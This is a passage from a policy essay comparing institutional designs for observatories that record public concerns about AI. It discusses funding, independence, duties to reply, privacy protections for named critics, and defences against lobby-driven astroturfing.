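Coldicutt doubts that more consultation would have shortened it. Poll respondents answer the client's questions, and the organisers of a citizens' jury set its scope beforehand. Parents, patients and union members notice changes and talk about them in places that officials don't visit, such as support groups and faith groups. She therefore proposes a Digital Civil Society Observatory, a British public body that would gather what these groups notice, pay for research into new problems and assess the social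 effects of products. The science ministry would sponsor it, with half the money coming from the Treasury and half from the National Lottery Community Fund. The observatory would pass much of this money on to civil society organisations.

The case for paying civil society organisations is that companies have much more access to policymakers. Before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, ministers at the science ministry discussed policy with more than 50 AI and consulting firms. Coldicutt found no report of a British-headquartered civil society organisation attending the summit, although ten British technology research organisations did. She also cites an estimate that large technology companies spent €113 million a year on lobbying in Brussels. A European fund for civil society work on AI had supported €7.5 million of activity since 2020, or less than €2 million a year, so the companies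 spent around 60 times as much. This slightly overstates the gap, because the companies lobby on many subjects and their critics have other sources of money.

But paying the groups would change the record. Suppose the archive holds 40 statements about scheduling software in one year. The observatory then gives grants to three organisations of shop workers, and the next year's total is 120, of which 80 come from those three. A chart would appear to show concern tripling, although the number from everyone else stayed at 40. The 80 statements may well describe real problems that nobody had written down before. Analysts would have to mark them as funded and publish totals with and without them, and they should count the grants as spending to fill a gap in coverage.

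Grants can also make critics cautious. A charity that depends on the observatory may hesitate to say that the observatory has misread its members, and the observatory may hesitate to criticize its own funders. Splitting the money between the Treasury and the lottery fund gives less protection than it appears to, because the lottery fund is a public body that takes policy directions from ministers. Fixed payments over ten years, from sources that cannot all withdraw in the same budget, would protect the observatory's independence more than a rule about who sits on the board.

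Coldicutt also wants the observatory to publish policy proposals that promote public benefit. This would raise the same difficulty as the genome observatory and its charter did, since readers would expect the evidence to support the proposals.

### Comparing the hosts

| Host | Money | Material it can reach | Who could stop or steer it | Most likely readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Parliament** (the proposed EU unit) | Existing staff, no new funds | Amendments, hearings and debates, in 24 languages | Its own leadership | Committees |
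| **International body** (the OECD) | Member governments | Policies and contacts in many countries | Member governments | Ministries |
| **University** (the nanotechnology center) | Fixed-term grants | Surveys and recorded discussions, with participants' consent | The funder, when the grant ends | Researchers |
| **Network of civil groups** (Asia AI4D) | Fixed-term aid | Local cases, and people who avoid officials | The funders, when the project ends | Governments and campaigners in the region |
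| **Public body** (Coldicutt's proposal) | Treasury and lottery | Reports from charities, unions and community groups | Ministers | Regulators and ministries |
| **Self-funding technical body** (OBIA) | Fees | National statistics on technology use | Its board | The national government and press |

Hosts with the best access to decision-makers tend to be ones that decision-makers can close. An international body has the widest reach but would struggle to report that critics could not speak safely in a member country that funds it. A university can publish what it likes, but ministers may not read its work.

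None of these hosts can observe what happens inside companies. This would be the biggest problem for Verma and Williams's proposed nuclear observatory, because plant operators have security reasons to withhold information. A regulator that already inspects the plants would be the obvious partner. It could share a list of AI uses with the sensitive details removed, while another institution recorded the arguments about those uses.

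Dividing the work among several institutions probably makes sense for AI in general. A university or national library could keep the archive, with full copies in at least two other countries so that no single government could erase it. Civil society groups could collect statements from people who never write to a parliament. A parliamentary unit could use the archive and press for answers. The arrangement would be clumsy, and the partners would disagree about the codebook. But the archive would survive if the parliamentary unit closed, as the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment did.

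### From the record to a decision

The observatory's most frequent user would probably be someone like a committee clerk preparing a hearing on chatbots and children. She could look up every distinct objection to age checks since 2023, who raised it and what reply they received. If twelve people had raised an objection and no official had answered it, a committee member could put it to the minister the following week. Regulators would use the record to review old rules, while journalists and campaigners would want the list of unanswered concerns.

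Neither these people nor an observatory could make the minister give a good answer. Kefalogiannis looked for a way around this through the European AI Board, where representatives of the member states coordinate how they apply the AI Act. The act lets the Board invite other EU bodies to its meetings, and his draft calls on the Board's chair to invite the observatory. This would let the Parliament's staff hear national officials reason with one another, which outsiders rarely can. But the chair would be free to stop inviting the observatory if its reports became embarrassing.

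A duty to reply is more reliable. Since 2019, a permanent citizens' council in the German-speaking part of Belgium has chosen subjects for citizens' assemblies. The regional parliament must discuss each assembly's recommendations with the assembly's members and give reasons for any it rejects. Politicians keep the final say, but the duty produces a reply that an observatory records as uptake, with a date and a named person responsible.

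A parliament that hosted an observatory could adopt a similar rule. For example, if a concern had appeared in three kinds of forum for a year and no official had answered it, the responsible committee would have to publish a reply within three months. The committee could reply that the concern was mistaken. Its staff would soon learn to write generic replies, such as "we take this issue very seriously", so the coders would need a category for replies that don't address the reason given. The observatory would also have to limit how many concerns could qualify at once. If 60 did, the committee would have to publish about five replies a week and would have little time to consider each one.

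In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments and others. It planned the Dialogue's first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the next for New York in 2027. The Dialogue can't make law. Supporters of a Citizens' Track want ordinary people to deliberate on the same questions as the Dialogue and bring their recommendations to its meetings.

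A citizen's recommendation would have to pass at least four steps to change anything. Organisers would merge it with similar ones, the chairs would have to mention it in their account of the meeting, a government would have to take it up at home, and that government would have to adopt a rule. If half of the recommendations passed each step, about 6 in 100 would become law. An observatory could number the recommendations at the start and publish where each one stopped. Without that record, delegates could praise the citizens in their speeches and never say what had happened to the proposals.

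The Citizens' Track may also raise the suspicion that listening is a way to delay action. A minister who doesn't want to act can say that the public conversation is still going on, and an observatory that never finishes its work would let the minister say so indefinitely. Delay helps whoever gains from the present situation. It gives companies more time to sell a product already on the market, and it favours supporters of a moratorium already in force, which may be why the founders of the genome observatory were comfortable with slowness.

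An observatory can make it harder for governments to use public consultation as an excuse for delay by publishing on fixed dates, whatever the legislature is doing, and by refusing to start special studies that a minister has made a condition for acting. It could also record when a government promised to decide after hearing from the public, and how many months have passed since then. It should watch for governments that act without listening enough too, since a fixed calendar would not have made Colombia's officials listen more before they published their AI roadmap.

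### A list of critics

An archive that sorts arguments by name, date and subject also lists the critics of a government or company. Even if every statement in it is already public, combining them makes each critic's record easier to find. A warehouse worker may have spoken once at a council meeting, written one letter to a newspaper and signed one petition. Her employer would be unlikely to find all three today, but could find them with a single search of a good archive.

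Corporate public affairs departments would want such a tool, but state-run archives carry a worse risk. Kefalogiannis's draft would have had the observatory help monitor European political parties as well as elections. His concern with how parties use AI was legitimate. But the unit would answer to a leadership that those parties elect, and the governing majority would decide which staff watched the opposition.

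European data protection law treats a person's political opinions as especially sensitive, so an observatory in the EU would need a legal basis for storing them and safeguards for using them. One simple safeguard would be to name ministers, companies and other organisations but describe private individuals by their role, such as "warehouse worker, Poland". A separate institution would keep the key that links roles to names. In a small group, a description can identify someone as clearly as a name does, as with "the imam who objected at the meeting in a village of 300 people", so the public version could leave out any group with fewer than ten speakers.

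If an observatory removes speakers' names, analysts can't easily tell whether one person has made an argument 50 times or 50 people have made it once. They also can't track how an individual's views change, which Poole-Dayan and colleagues did with the MIT students. Giving each speaker a random code would let analysts do both, but someone could still identify a speaker by searching for a quotation online. For people in real danger, the observatory should paraphrase their statements or not collect them.

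Once officials begin to use the record, lobbies will try to get their own concerns into it. An observatory might, for example, base its alarms on how many kinds of forum a concern has reached. A trade association that wants to weaken a rule could then pay a think tank for a report on the rule's cost to small firms, place two opinion articles, and ask a friendly MP to put a question to the minister. The concern would reach newspapers, parliament and the policy literature within a month, for much less than an advertising campaign would cost and without anyone lying.

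Keeping the alarm rule secret would make this harder, but then nobody outside could check the alarms, and lobbyists with friends on the staff would learn the rule anyway. It would be better to publish the rule and count each concern's origins. Coders would trace each statement back as far as they could, and statements that came from one paid campaign would count as one, like the eight states' complaints against OpenAI. If the trade association's report, articles and question all had the same source, the concern would have one origin and would not set off an alarm.

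This rule would catch clumsy campaigns more often than skilful ones. A company that can hire many apparently independent speakers will look like a broad movement, while the observatory will count a small charity that openly gives its volunteers a template only once. The observatory could ask organisations to declare who paid for a statement and flag those that refuse. Its staff could also ask a random sample of speakers how they became involved in the subject, since a worker who has dealt with the software will usually be able to describe how it affected her.
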